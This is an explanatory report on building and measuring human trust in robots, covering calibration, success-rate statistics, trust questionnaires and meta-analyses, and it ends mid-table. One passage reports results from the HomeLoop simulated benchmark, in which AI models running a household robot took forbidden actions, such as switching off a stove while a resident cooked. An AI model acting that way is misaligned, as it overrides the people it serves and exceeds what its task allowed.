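# Building User Trust in Robots Through Transparency, Consistent Performance and Honesty About Limits

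## What trust in a robot is and when it is deserved

Trust in a robot is a person's willingness to depend on it when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Research on trust in human-robot interaction grew out of older work on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control, where operators had to decide how much to let a machine run unsupervised. People now face the same decision in kitchens and on hospital wards, often without training in how to make it.

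*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows what a person can do with information about a robot. Its example is a home robot asked to put a vase away on a shelf. If the robot nearly always succeeds, its owner can let it work with little supervision. If it often fails, the owner can watch closely, teach it more, or keep it away from the vase. An owner who knows that the likely failure is a dropped vase can also stand ready to catch it.

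When a robot is working around a vase and a shelf, trust is the owner's willingness to leave the room, and reliance is actually leaving. Trustworthiness is how far the robot deserves to be left alone with that particular vase and shelf.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

Everyday speech treats trust and reliance as the same thing, and so did much early research. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguished them using a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, and other factors can keep trust from leading to it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on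 takes more effort than doing the job themselves.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that people may also have to rely on a system they have a low opinion of. A patient who cannot reach a cup takes it from the robot whatever they think of the robot. So an engineer who sees people using a machine cannot conclude that they trust it, or that they should.

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Willingness is closer to action than attitude is, but both definitions require that the person has something to lose. If the vase is plastic, the question of trust hardly arises. The paper also argues that predictability does not amount to trust. When a boss always punishes whoever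 brings bad news, employees can predict the punishment, and so they don't want to bring him any. Similarly, a robot that drops one glass in four, month after month, performs consistently but not well enough.

Some sociologists would object to speaking of trust in robots at all. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) set out the case that nobody can trust a robot in the sense in which people trust one another. Trust between people binds both sides. The trusted person could betray the other for personal gain, and the one who trusts gives up the right to judge every move. A robot can disappoint its owner but cannot betray anyone, so depending on it looks like reliance on a tool. Wacquez and colleagues also note that people bring moral expectations to robots anyway, and may react to a breach much as they would if a person had let them down.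 They propose a broader notion of trust, as a practical way of dealing with the world without first working everything out.

The objection affects how the vase's owner would describe the decision more than the decision itself. It matters more when someone calls a robot honest or caring. A robot has no interests that would give it a reason to lie, but the company that wrote its instructions and advertising does, so questions about honesty are best put to the company.

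### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use a graph to show when trust is the right amount. The horizontal axis is the machine's capability, the vertical axis is the person's trust, and a diagonal line marks where the two match. Trust on the line is calibrated, trust above it is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust.

*CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for trust in AI systems, turns the distance from the line into a number:

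Δ = H − M

The gap Δ is H − M, where H is an estimate of the person's trust and M is an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. The designer picks a tolerance, τ, which should be smaller in riskier settings. Trust counts as calibrated if Δ lies between −τ and τ, as over-trust if Δ is above τ, and as under-trust if Δ is below −τ. If an owner's trust is 0.9 and the robot's trustworthiness is 0.75, the gap of 0.15 might be fine for sorting socks, with a tolerance of 0.2, but too wide for the vase, with a tolerance of 0.05. The subtraction only makes sense if H and M use the same scale, and the result is no more accurate than those estimates.

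Even when trust is perfectly calibrated, the decision to watch a robot also depends on the value of what it might break and of the owner's time. Suppose a vase is worth 200 euros, the owner's time spent watching is worth 5 euros, and watching always prevents a breakage. Leaving the room makes sense only if the chance of a breakage is below 5/200, or 2.5%. An owner who correctly believes that the robot breaks one vase in twenty (5%) should stay. If the vase is worth 20 euros, the break-even point rises to 25%, and the same owner, trusting the robot just as much, can leave.

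Calibration measured only as an average can also hide errors in a user's trust. Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user with poor resolution who trusts a robot equally whether it grasps objects successfully 60% or 90% of the time. If this user expects 75% in both cases, the average error is zero, but the user overrates the weaker robot by 15 percentage points, underrates the better one by the same amount, and may well make the wrong decision about each.

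Specificity is about what exactly a person trusts. Functional specificity means trusting each function or mode separately, which avoids the mistake Pagliarani and co-authors describe of assuming that a robot that grasps reliably will also hand things over safely. Temporal specificity means adjusting trust as the robot's capability changes from moment to moment. If the robot finds the shelf easily at noon and poorly at dusk, an owner with high temporal specificity stays in the room in the evening.

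All of these describe the user's judgment, but Pagliarani and colleagues put the burden on the robot's design, which has to make differences in capability visible to the user. How much trust a robot deserves also changes over time. A software update may improve a robot while its owner still judges it by its first day, or the hardware may wear out while months without incident make the owner more confident. Pagliarani and colleagues think the most important case is the person who has come to overtrust a robot after many routine handovers.

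In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse from disuse, two things people do when they trust a machine too much or too little. Misuse is over-reliance, in which people stop monitoring the machine or let it bias their decisions. For example, it is misuse to leave the robot alone with the vase because it has never broken a mug. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground.

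Disuse is under-reliance, the neglect of a machine that would have done the job. Lee and See give the example of paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause, because designers often set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. A robot might, for example, stop and beep when its sensors detect a person in its path. If someone is there in one move out of 1,000, and the detector catches nearly every real case but goes off wrongly in 5% of the others, the owner hears about fifty false warnings for each real one and may well soon stop using the robot.

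Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without enough regard for the role left to people. An example would be a warehouse that gives all the lifting to robots and leaves one bored worker to watch twenty of them. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which is a reason not to blame the user for every bad decision.

### What each of the three factors gives the user

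Consistent performance is evidence of how a robot will perform in future. If a robot has shelved forty vases without breaking any, its owner has some evidence about how it will handle the forty-first, but still doesn't know why it succeeded. The robot may handle fragile things with care, or all forty vases may have been squat and heavy.

Transparency helps people judge whether a robot deserves trust. It means making the robot's state, intentions, reasons and expected results observable, so that a person can interpret its record instead of just counting successes. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends simple feedback that shows what the robot saw and why it responded. If the display shows that the robot mistook a glass shelf for empty air, the owner learns more from that failure than from a dozen successes.

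Stated limits show an owner where a robot's record stops being useful evidence. If the limits are "nothing made of thin glass, nothing heavier than a kilogram", the owner knows that the robot's record with the forty vases is no guide to how it will handle a crystal decanter. Such a statement is only a disclaimer unless there is a record behind it. But giving the record without the limits encourages the owner to assume that a robot that can handle mugs can also handle vases, which is the mistake that low specificity produces. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, use the term "justified trust" for confidence in a robot whose actual capabilities meet people's expectations and which communicates enough for them to understand its behaviour. They also warn that too much information overwhelms people.

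Lee and See similarly divide the information that supports trust into performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). People infer one from another, such as when they guess how a machine works from its results, or the reverse. Trust that rests on several of these lasts better than trust that rests on one. For example, an owner who knows only the robot's success record may give up on it the first time it smashes a vase, while one who understands that the gripper slipped on a wet surface can go on using the robot but not give it wet objects.

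Mayer and his co-authors trace a person's trustworthiness to ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is specific to a domain. A company may trust a brilliant analyst with the figures but not with an important customer, and someone may likewise trust a good robot arm with its usual work but not with handing over a knife. Consistent performance is mostly evidence of ability.

Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts, and one sign of it is that words match actions. Honesty about limits is part of integrity. If the maker says that the robot cannot handle thin glass, and this turns out to be true, users have more reason to believe the maker's other statements. Lee and See pair integrity with process, which connects it to transparency. A user who can see how the robot works can check whether it keeps to its rules.

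Benevolence is harder to apply to a robot, because a robot wants nothing. Mayer and colleagues define it as the trusted party wanting to do good to the other person, apart from any profit, and they link it to having no motive to lie. The nearest equivalent in a robot is the purpose its maker built it for, but a company that sells robots does have a motive to lie. Admitting something that might lose it a sale is therefore better evidence of the company's goodwill than giving the robot a friendly face.

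The three qualities can vary independently, and too little of any one can undermine trust. Wacquez and colleagues sort robot failures the same way, into poor performance, broken rules or promises, and apparent ill intent. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* uses only two kinds of trust, one based on performance and one on feeling respected and safe from deception, and finds them inseparable in care settings. People will ignore a robot that does not work, however friendly it is, but they also need to understand an accurate robot before they will welcome it.

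### Raising trust, and matching it to the robot

There is a case for raising trust, because a robot can't help anyone if nobody uses it. *Astro, I'm Home!* (2026), a study of why people accept home robots, treats the connection between trust and acceptance as well established. Pagliarani and co-authors observe that too little trust also tends to persist, because people who expect little of a robot rarely interact with it and so never discover what it can do. In medicine, rejecting a sound system can itself do harm, according to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026).

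More trust is a poor general goal, though. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings. She recommends trusting the trustworthy and refusing to trust the rest. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) describe a similar change of mind in research on computers, which once sought more trust so that people would adopt new technology and now has to deal with too much of it. They even treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of trouble. That is a sensible warning for a machine that can hurt someone, but it seems too strict for a robot that sorts socks, where complete trust might be warranted and would be harmless anyway.

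A maker can raise trust and keep it calibrated by improving a robot and letting people see the improvement. The two aims conflict when trust rises but the robot stays the same. Pagliarani and co-authors want designers to maximise the robot's trustworthiness and match people's expectations to it, which they call "matching rather than maximizing". They add that overestimating and underestimating a robot are not equally serious errors: the first can lead to physical contact that the person did not expect, while the second leaves a useful capability unused.

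Their framework divides trustworthiness into three dimensions. Safety means keeping physical risk within bounds that suit the task and the user, and recovering safely when something goes wrong. Behavioural intelligibility means people can anticipate the robot's movements and tell what it is trying to do. Perceptual alignment means people have an accurate understanding of the robot's capabilities and role. Designers can work on each dimension through the robot's body, control system and communication.

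A robot can do well on one dimension of trustworthiness and fail on another. Consider a humanoid that hands a cup of water to an elderly patient. It might deliver every cup but press too hard on a frail hand. It might be gentle but leave the patient unsure whether it is about to hand over the cup or set it down. It might also be gentle and make its intention clear, but look so soft that the patient leans on it. Pagliarani and co-authors therefore reject a single trustworthiness score and want evidence on all three dimensions, for stated users, tasks and conditions. They present these requirements as a research agenda that still has to be validated.

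They consider the matter urgent because robots are moving into places where people live and work. More than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have already worked in private homes, and companies including Tesla, Figure, Sunday Robotics and 1X are developing more robots for these settings. Factories can train operators and fence off machines, but homes contain people with no expertise and bystanders, such as visiting grandchildren, who never chose the robot or read its manual. Companies also have a commercial incentive to get robots adopted and make them look capable.

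The idea of calibrating trust also fits some household tasks poorly. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibration suits problems where the options and goal are settled and the right answer can be known. Moving a vase to a shelf without breaking it is one example. But an owner may also ask a robot to make the living room nice for guests or keep an elderly father company. These tasks have no right answer to check against, and the owner's idea of a good result may change while the robot works, so there is no fixed standard for calibrating trust. Benk and Sokol want AI systems to help people work out what they want and how to decide, with handing over the decision as only one option. A maker can still measure the parts of these tasks that have a right answer, such as how often the robot breaks something while tidying.

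## Measuring the robot's reliability and people's reliance on it

Checking whether an owner's trust is calibrated requires measuring both the robot's reliability and how much the owner trusts it. Engineers measure reliability by running trials. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires or by watching what the owner does, and these two methods often produce different results.

### Defining the task and counting successes

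Reliability is the probability that a robot completes a stated task under stated conditions, so testers need to write down the task, the conditions and what counts as success before the first trial. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe three of their own team watching a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. After pouring, the robot hesitated, then put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Two watchers called this a failure and the third called it a success. A better criterion would have required the robot to pour out all the ice and put the cup back upright. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the criterion and that someone else score the trials, which makes vague wording easier to spot.

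The criterion may also need to cover actions the robot should not take. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated test, AI models run a household robot along with the home's cameras, stove and alarms. If a pan fire sets off the smoke alarm, the model must switch off the stove and call the emergency services, but if a resident's cooking sets it off, taking either action counts as a failure. Six models failed 122 of their 240 runs, and in 42 of those failures they did something the task forbade.

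Conditions include details that people hardly notice, such as lighting and the exact position of each object. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding robot that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from one set of starting positions. After the lab was reorganised, the robot failed all eight attempts from the same positions. They suggest laying a picture of the original scene over the live camera image and moving objects until the two match.

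Scorers make mistakes too. For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute had other people re-score about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-world attempts, and the second scorers disagreed with the first about success in 2.31% of cases. Errors at that rate hardly matter when a robot succeeds half the time, but if it succeeds 98% of the time, they could be as common as its failures.

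A pass-or-fail score also doesn't show where a robot fails. One program that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested served a pancake successfully in only 4 of 23 attempts, but it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time. It failed when lifting the pancake onto the plate, so a person would only need to help with that last step.

### How far to believe a success rate

A robot that succeeds in 9 of 10 trials has a task success rate of 90%, but its reliability could be quite different. A confidence interval gives the range of reliabilities that fit the result. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses a common version, the Wilson interval:

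(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the success rate in the test, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 9 successes in 10 trials, the formula gives 0.79 ± 0.19, or about 60% to 98%. If testers repeated the 10-trial test many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the robot's true reliability.

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
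|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |

An owner would treat a 60% robot and a 98% robot very differently, and ten trials cannot tell them apart.

Even a long run without failures leaves some doubt about a robot's reliability. If a robot fails with probability p, its chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. A robot that breaks one vase in a hundred would therefore have about a 5% chance of handling 300 vases without breaking any. As a rule of thumb, after n trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n.

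According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, it takes about 356 trials of each robot program to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one reliably. Researchers often run far fewer. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of 113 papers on robot hands, found that 89 reported experiments on real robots, and 19 of those did not give the number of trials. Where papers gave a number for each task or condition, the most common was ten. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark that itself uses ten trials per task, recommends at least 100 for conclusions about a single task. The Toyota team ran 50 real trials and generally 200 simulated ones for each task, program and condition.

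*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reduces the number of trials needed by combining partial credit with a sequential test, in which testers check the results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a comparison from that work that took 80 trials with pass-or-fail scores but 18 with graded ones. This method is more useful to an engineer choosing between two programs than to an owner, because a robot can earn partial credit for carrying a vase most of the way to the shelf and still break it.

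Another approach, in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), supplements a few real trials with many simulated ones. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that this reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when simulated and real results agree closely, but not at all when they don't. In one case the survey cites, a program succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts at a task and 47 of 50 real ones.

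All these calculations assume that trials are independent. If a robot knocks a shelf askew on its third attempt and then misses it seven times, all eight failures have one cause. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark for factory robots, therefore recommends treating a whole run of connected jobs as one observation, or accounting for the links between jobs in some other way. A tester may learn much less from ten runs of 30 jobs than from 300 independent trials.

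### Why a rate from one kitchen may not hold in another

A thousand trials in one kitchen would give a precise estimate of a robot's success rate, but only for that kitchen. *HomeLoop* moved Gemma 4 31B, an open AI model, from the main simulated house to ten others. Its success rate on the same mix of tasks fell from 60.3% in the main house to 42.0% in the new homes. Of the 11 tasks it had passed in the main house, it failed 9 in at least one other home. The model never took a forbidden action in the main house, but it did so 15 times in the other homes, and in seven of eight it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. The tasks were feasible, since a scripted program with full knowledge of each home completed all of them.

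Changing the objects can lower a robot's success rate more than changing the house. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a robot program that put a book in a caddy 98.7% of the time succeeded only 2.0% of the time when researchers replaced the book with a different kind of object. One way this happens is that the robot goes for a familiar object instead of the unfamiliar one. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), researchers used a video-generating model to predict what a robot would do, and many of the predicted failures with unfamiliar objects were of this kind. For example, the robot approached a banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl. The predictions ranked different kinds of change by difficulty much as real trials did, but the predicted success rates were too low, so such a simulator is useful for finding the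 changes a robot handles badly but poor for estimating how often it will succeed.

Success during development can be misleading for a similar reason. *SEAR* (2026) studies AI agents that write and practise their own robot control programs. One agent's program succeeded in 94.4% of tests close to what it had practised, 66.0% of tests with simulated hardware faults, and 47.7% of tests with a changed scene. On a real robot, the success rate was also higher during practice than in the test, because the agent reset the scene itself and rarely created difficult starting positions. Product demonstrations can mislead in the same way, because the people filming them also arrange the scene.

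Some current benchmarks test in unfamiliar places from the start. The *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of AI agents in ten simulated kitchens with new layouts, fixtures and objects, using 50 tasks with five attempts each. The simulator also provides the code that decides whether the robot has succeeded and the current values that the code checks, neither of which is available in a real kitchen. For someone about to install the robot in a new kitchen, the number of kitchens tested matters more than the 250 attempts. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* similarly argues that testers learn more from new objects than from more attempts with the same ones.

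A success rate in a research paper is also a poor forecast of how a robot will perform in a buyer's home. The Toyota team made its tasks difficult, aiming for success rates near 50%, because this makes differences between programs easier to see. The team notes that it could have raised or lowered the rates by changing the difficulty. An owner would get a better forecast by recording the robot's first few dozen attempts at home, with the owner's own crockery.

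### When checking is worthwhile

The break-even point of 2.5% for the 200-euro vase comes from a rule that works for other tasks too. If a robot fails with probability p, a failure costs L and a check costs c, an owner who never checks loses p × L per task on average, while one whose checks always prevent the loss pays only c. So checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

or, equivalently, when p is greater than c/L.

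Suppose a robot that puts away frozen food sometimes leaves the freezer door ajar, which spoils 60 euros' worth of food. Checking the door takes the owner a minute, which she values at 50 cents, so checking is worthwhile if the robot fails more than 0.83% of the time (0.50/60). If the robot has closed the door properly in 90 of 100 tests, its failure rate is probably between 6% and 17%. Not checking would then cost more than 3 euros per task on average, so the owner should check every time.

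The decision is less clear after 300 tests without an open door. The failure rate could still be about 1%, which would make the average loss 60 cents, slightly more than the cost of looking. A cautious owner would keep checking for another 60 tasks. If those all went well too, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to 0.83%, and the owner could stop.

Checks miss some failures. If a glance catches only a share d of them, checking is worthwhile when p × d × L > c. A freezer door can look shut when it isn't, so suppose d is 80%. The break-even point then rises to 1.04%, and the owner could stop checking after the first 300 tasks. Because the check is less effective, the robot doesn't need quite as good a record before the owner can skip it.

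People already seem to consider the consequences of a mistake when deciding whether to rely on advice. Research reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* suggests that they rely less on wrong advice when a mistake would hurt, such as sending a boss an unprofessional email, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet.

The rule works best for losses that an owner can put a price on and could afford several times, and it is a poor guide to injuries. Pagliarani and colleagues define risk as a combination of a harm's severity and likelihood, and they warn that a single unexplained lunge may matter more than many ordinary trials. For a robot that could burn a child, it makes more sense to set a maximum acceptable failure rate and add physical safeguards than to ask whether supervision is worthwhile. The right value of p also varies between attempts, so a robot that could estimate its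 own chance of success would let its owner check only the doubtful ones.

### What trust questionnaires measure

According to *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), researchers most often cite a 12-item trust questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) uses a four-item adaptation. People rate statements such as "I can trust the robot system" from 1 to 7, and the average is their trust score. But a tester cannot directly compare a trust score of 5.5 out of 7 with a robot's success rate of 90%.

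On Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI, made for human-robot interaction, people estimate percentages, such as how much of the time the robot was reliable, and a tester can compare their answers with the robot's record. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used it alongside a scale for industrial robots that includes an item on whether the robot's movements made the person uneasy. Someone could rate a robot arm 95% reliable and still flinch when it swings past. Both scales rely on what people remember afterwards.

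Newer instruments are shorter or more specific. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes the S-TIAS, a three-item version of the Jian scale. Its scores changed when researchers changed how trustworthy a system was, and they predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. According to the review, however, a high or low score does not by itself show good judgment. The Trust in AI Scale covers qualities such as ability, integrity and transparency, while another test, TOAST, separates how well people think they understand a system from how well they think it performs.

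These instruments are not interchangeable. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) found that the Jian scale and one by Chancey and colleagues measure different things. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people rated their trust during a task and filled in a questionnaire afterwards. The two measures correlated moderately (0.40) when the partner was a robot, but not significantly when it was an AI or a human.

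A score also depends on who is answering. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that scores on the Jian scale after an experiment rose with both the automation's reliability and people's general tendency to trust automation. Two owners who see the same robot do the same things could therefore give it different scores.

Asking people more questions about their trust does not always measure it better. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people in the UK judge 15 AI assessments of skin lesions. For each assessment, people rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy, but they had trouble telling the three apart. A tester who wants to know how often someone expects a robot to succeed should probably ask for that number directly.

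Many studies measure trust only with questionnaires. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on trust in human-like machines, counted 46 studies that used only self-reports and 7 that also measured decisions or actions. In five of those seven, people judged hypothetical scenarios or static pictures and never interacted with a working machine. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025) found that 26.5% of the studies it reviewed used questions written just for that study, which makes their results hard to compare.

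### What behaviour measures

Behavioural measures show what people do when their decision has consequences. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) lists behaviours that earlier researchers have used to measure trust, including the ones below. Each can have causes other than trust.

| Behaviour | What the tester records | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | How often the person follows the robot's advice | The person had already reached the same decision |
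| Takeover | How often the person stops or corrects the robot | The person is good at the job or enjoys it |
| Monitoring | How long the person watches the robot or checks its work | The person has nothing else to do |
| Delegation | How much of the work the person gives the robot | The person is too busy to do it |
| Bets | How much money the person stakes on the robot's success | The person likes gambling |

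Patton distinguishes acting when an alarm sounds from staying put when it doesn't, and testers need to count the two separately. False alarms make people slower to act, while missed dangers make them less willing to assume they are safe when no alarm sounds. A single figure for how often someone agrees with a robot would mix the two behaviors.

Body movements can add detail. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) recorded people working with a robot arm that poured chemicals. Their model used measurements such as head position, reaction time and the smoothness of the robot's motion to predict, with 84% accuracy, which of two robot movements a person would prefer as more trustworthy. This doesn't show whether either movement deserved trust. The signals are also ambiguous. Some research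 links moving around more to discomfort, but people who lack confidence in a robot may also freeze. Heart rate and other bodily signals are similarly ambiguous, according to *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025).

Goroza and colleagues have designed an experiment that would measure trust, reliance and capability on the same scale. People sort shapes on a conveyor belt with a simulated robot that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of them in time. They can change the robot's share of the work whenever they like, and the game pauses regularly so they can report how much they trust it. A player who gives 70% of the work to a robot that can handle 50% is relying on it too much, regardless of how much trust they report.

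### Why the two measures disagree

Patton collected studies that measured both people's trust in automation and how much they used it or followed its advice. The average correlation between the two was 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in reliance. Trust had a somewhat stronger correlation with monitoring (−0.31), with people who trusted the automation more tending to look at it less. A later version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance.

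The individual correlations behind this average ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and some came from studies with only six participants. Most of the studies also compared different people with one another, so they don't rule out that an owner relies on a robot more as their trust grows. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), people supervising a robot reported more reliance when they reported more trust, which seems to suggest a closer connection. But both measures came from survey answers, and people may simply describe themselves consistently.

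Part of the explanation is that people compare the robot with themselves. In Patton's own experiments, people used automation more when they trusted it more and had less confidence in their own ability. An owner who rates the robot 7 out of 10 and themselves 9 will probably carry the vase without it, while a clumsier owner who trusts the robot equally will let it do the job. How demanding people found the work also affected whether they used the automation.

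### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

The most useful behavioural test separates the cases where the robot was right from those where it was wrong. Suppose a robot recommends whether each garment can go in the dryer, and 80 of its 100 recommendations are right. The user follows 76 of those 80 and 15 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Robot right | Robot wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User follows | 76 | 15 | 91 |
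| User overrules | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Under-reliance is the share of right recommendations that the user overrules, here 4/80, or 5%. Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that the user follows, here 15/20, or 75%. The user makes 81 correct decisions, 76 by following the robot and 5 by overruling it. Following the robot every time would have produced 80, so the user's supervision improved the result by only one garment.

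A trust score could miss this completely. If the user says that the robot is right 80% of the time, their trust is perfectly calibrated on average. A second user could give the same answer and also follow 91 recommendations, but follow all 80 of the right ones and 11 of the wrong ones, making 89 correct decisions. The two users differ in how well they tell good advice from bad, which neither the trust score nor the rate of agreement measures. If most of the robot's mistakes involve wool, the first user may only need to learn to check the wool.

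The 75% figure can also be misleading, because a user who follows wrong advice may not have known any better. Most of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, which concern AI advice in general, therefore have people decide once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Suppose our user's first decision was right for 8 of the 20 garments that the robot got wrong, and they kept to it for 5 of those 8. They gave up a correct judgment only 3 times. In the other 12 cases, the user had already made the same mistake as the robot, so telling them to rely on their own judgment would not have helped.

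This kind of counting is harder when a robot acts than when it gives advice. If an owner grabs a vase before the robot can lift it, nobody finds out whether the robot would have dropped it. A tester can avoid this problem by staging the failures or by running the interrupted attempts in simulation.

Over-reliance is also hardest to measure with the most reliable robots, because they make few mistakes. Even with 20 wrong recommendations, the 95% interval around the 75% figure runs from 53% to 89%. If a robot is right 99% of the time, a tester needs about 2,000 recommendations to see 20 mistakes. Staging extra mistakes is quicker, but people who see a robot go wrong once in five attempts soon start watching it, so they may be more careful in the test than at home.

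## Making performance consistent

Owners learn about a robot mostly by watching it work, so the obvious way to earn their trust is to make the robot succeed more often. The evidence supports this, although it comes from only a few studies. It also suggests that when and how a robot fails can matter as much as how often it fails.

### How much performance affects trust

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) collected 29 studies from 1996 to 2010 to average their results, but most lacked the data to be included in every calculation. Correlations between trust and other factors averaged 0.26 across ten studies. Experimental comparisons between conditions had an average effect size, d, of 0.71 across eleven studies. The effect size d is the difference between two average trust scores divided by the standard deviation,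 which measures how widely individual scores spread. At 0.71, the average person in the higher-trust condition trusts the robot more than about 76% of people in the other condition.

Those averages mix everything researchers had tried, from the robot's personality to the difficulty of the task. Hancock and colleagues also calculated them separately for each kind of factor:

| Factor | Average correlation with trust | Average experimental effect (d) |
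|---|---|---|
| Robot's performance, such as its failure rate | 0.34 (5 studies) | 0.71 (2 studies) |
| Robot's attributes, such as its personality | 0.03 (5 studies) | 0.47 (8 studies) |
| Environment, such as the task and team | 0.11 (4 studies) | 0.47 (5 studies) |
| The person | 0.09 (7 studies) | −0.02 (2 studies) |

Performance ranks first in both columns, but its experimental effect comes from only two studies, and Hancock and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the figure less stable. The columns differ on the robot's attributes, which had almost no correlation with trust but a fair-sized effect in experiments. Nearly all the studies measured trust by asking people about it once, after they had finished with the robot.

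Inconsistent performance can stop people from using a robot at all. Hancock and colleagues also describe a robot called SWORD, which the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. Soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly.

Hancock updated the review with different co-authors in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021). It keeps the division into person, robot and context, and identifies factors in all three that significantly affect trust. The weak results for personal factors in 2011 therefore probably reflected a shortage of studies, as Hancock and colleagues suspected at the time.

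McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues reviewed research from 2011 to mid-2020 in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024). They screened 5,309 records but could use only 21 studies. The average effect on trust, excluding four outliers, was 0.33, measured as d corrected for small samples. They then grouped the studies by what made people vulnerable. The effect was 0.49 where people had to rely on a robot of uncertain competence, 0.26 where the robot asked for personal information, about the same where money was at stake, and 0.13 where people were close to a large, heavy robot.

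McKenna and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to build trust should concentrate on performance, but their data support this only weakly. If the four kinds of vulnerability made no difference, chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about half the time (p = 0.53). Most studies in the performance group changed the robot's voice, gaze or remarks, or compared a robot with a tablet. One compared a robot algorithm that learned with one that didn't, but McKenna and colleagues removed it as an outlier because its effect was so large (3.03). Engineers therefore can't use the figure of 0.49 to estimate how much trust a robot would gain by dropping fewer objects.

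### What happens when reliability drops

A single rating at the end of a session also can't show how trust changed during it. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, studied these changes in people operating a real robot on a slalom course. The operators could let the robot drive itself or share control with it. They had limited time and a second task, so they needed the autonomous mode. At preset points on the course, the robot became less reliable in that mode. After each navigation error, an audio message gave the number of wrong turns so far and the resulting penalty.

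The drops in reliability affected people's trust, when and how often they switched modes, and how well they thought they had performed. In a further analysis, people's trust was more closely related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. An operator who shares control may therefore blame or credit the robot for results that were partly their own doing.

Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* (2012), reanalysed the runs in which reliability had dropped:

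| When reliability dropped | Mode switches | Switches prompted by a warning |
|---|---|---|
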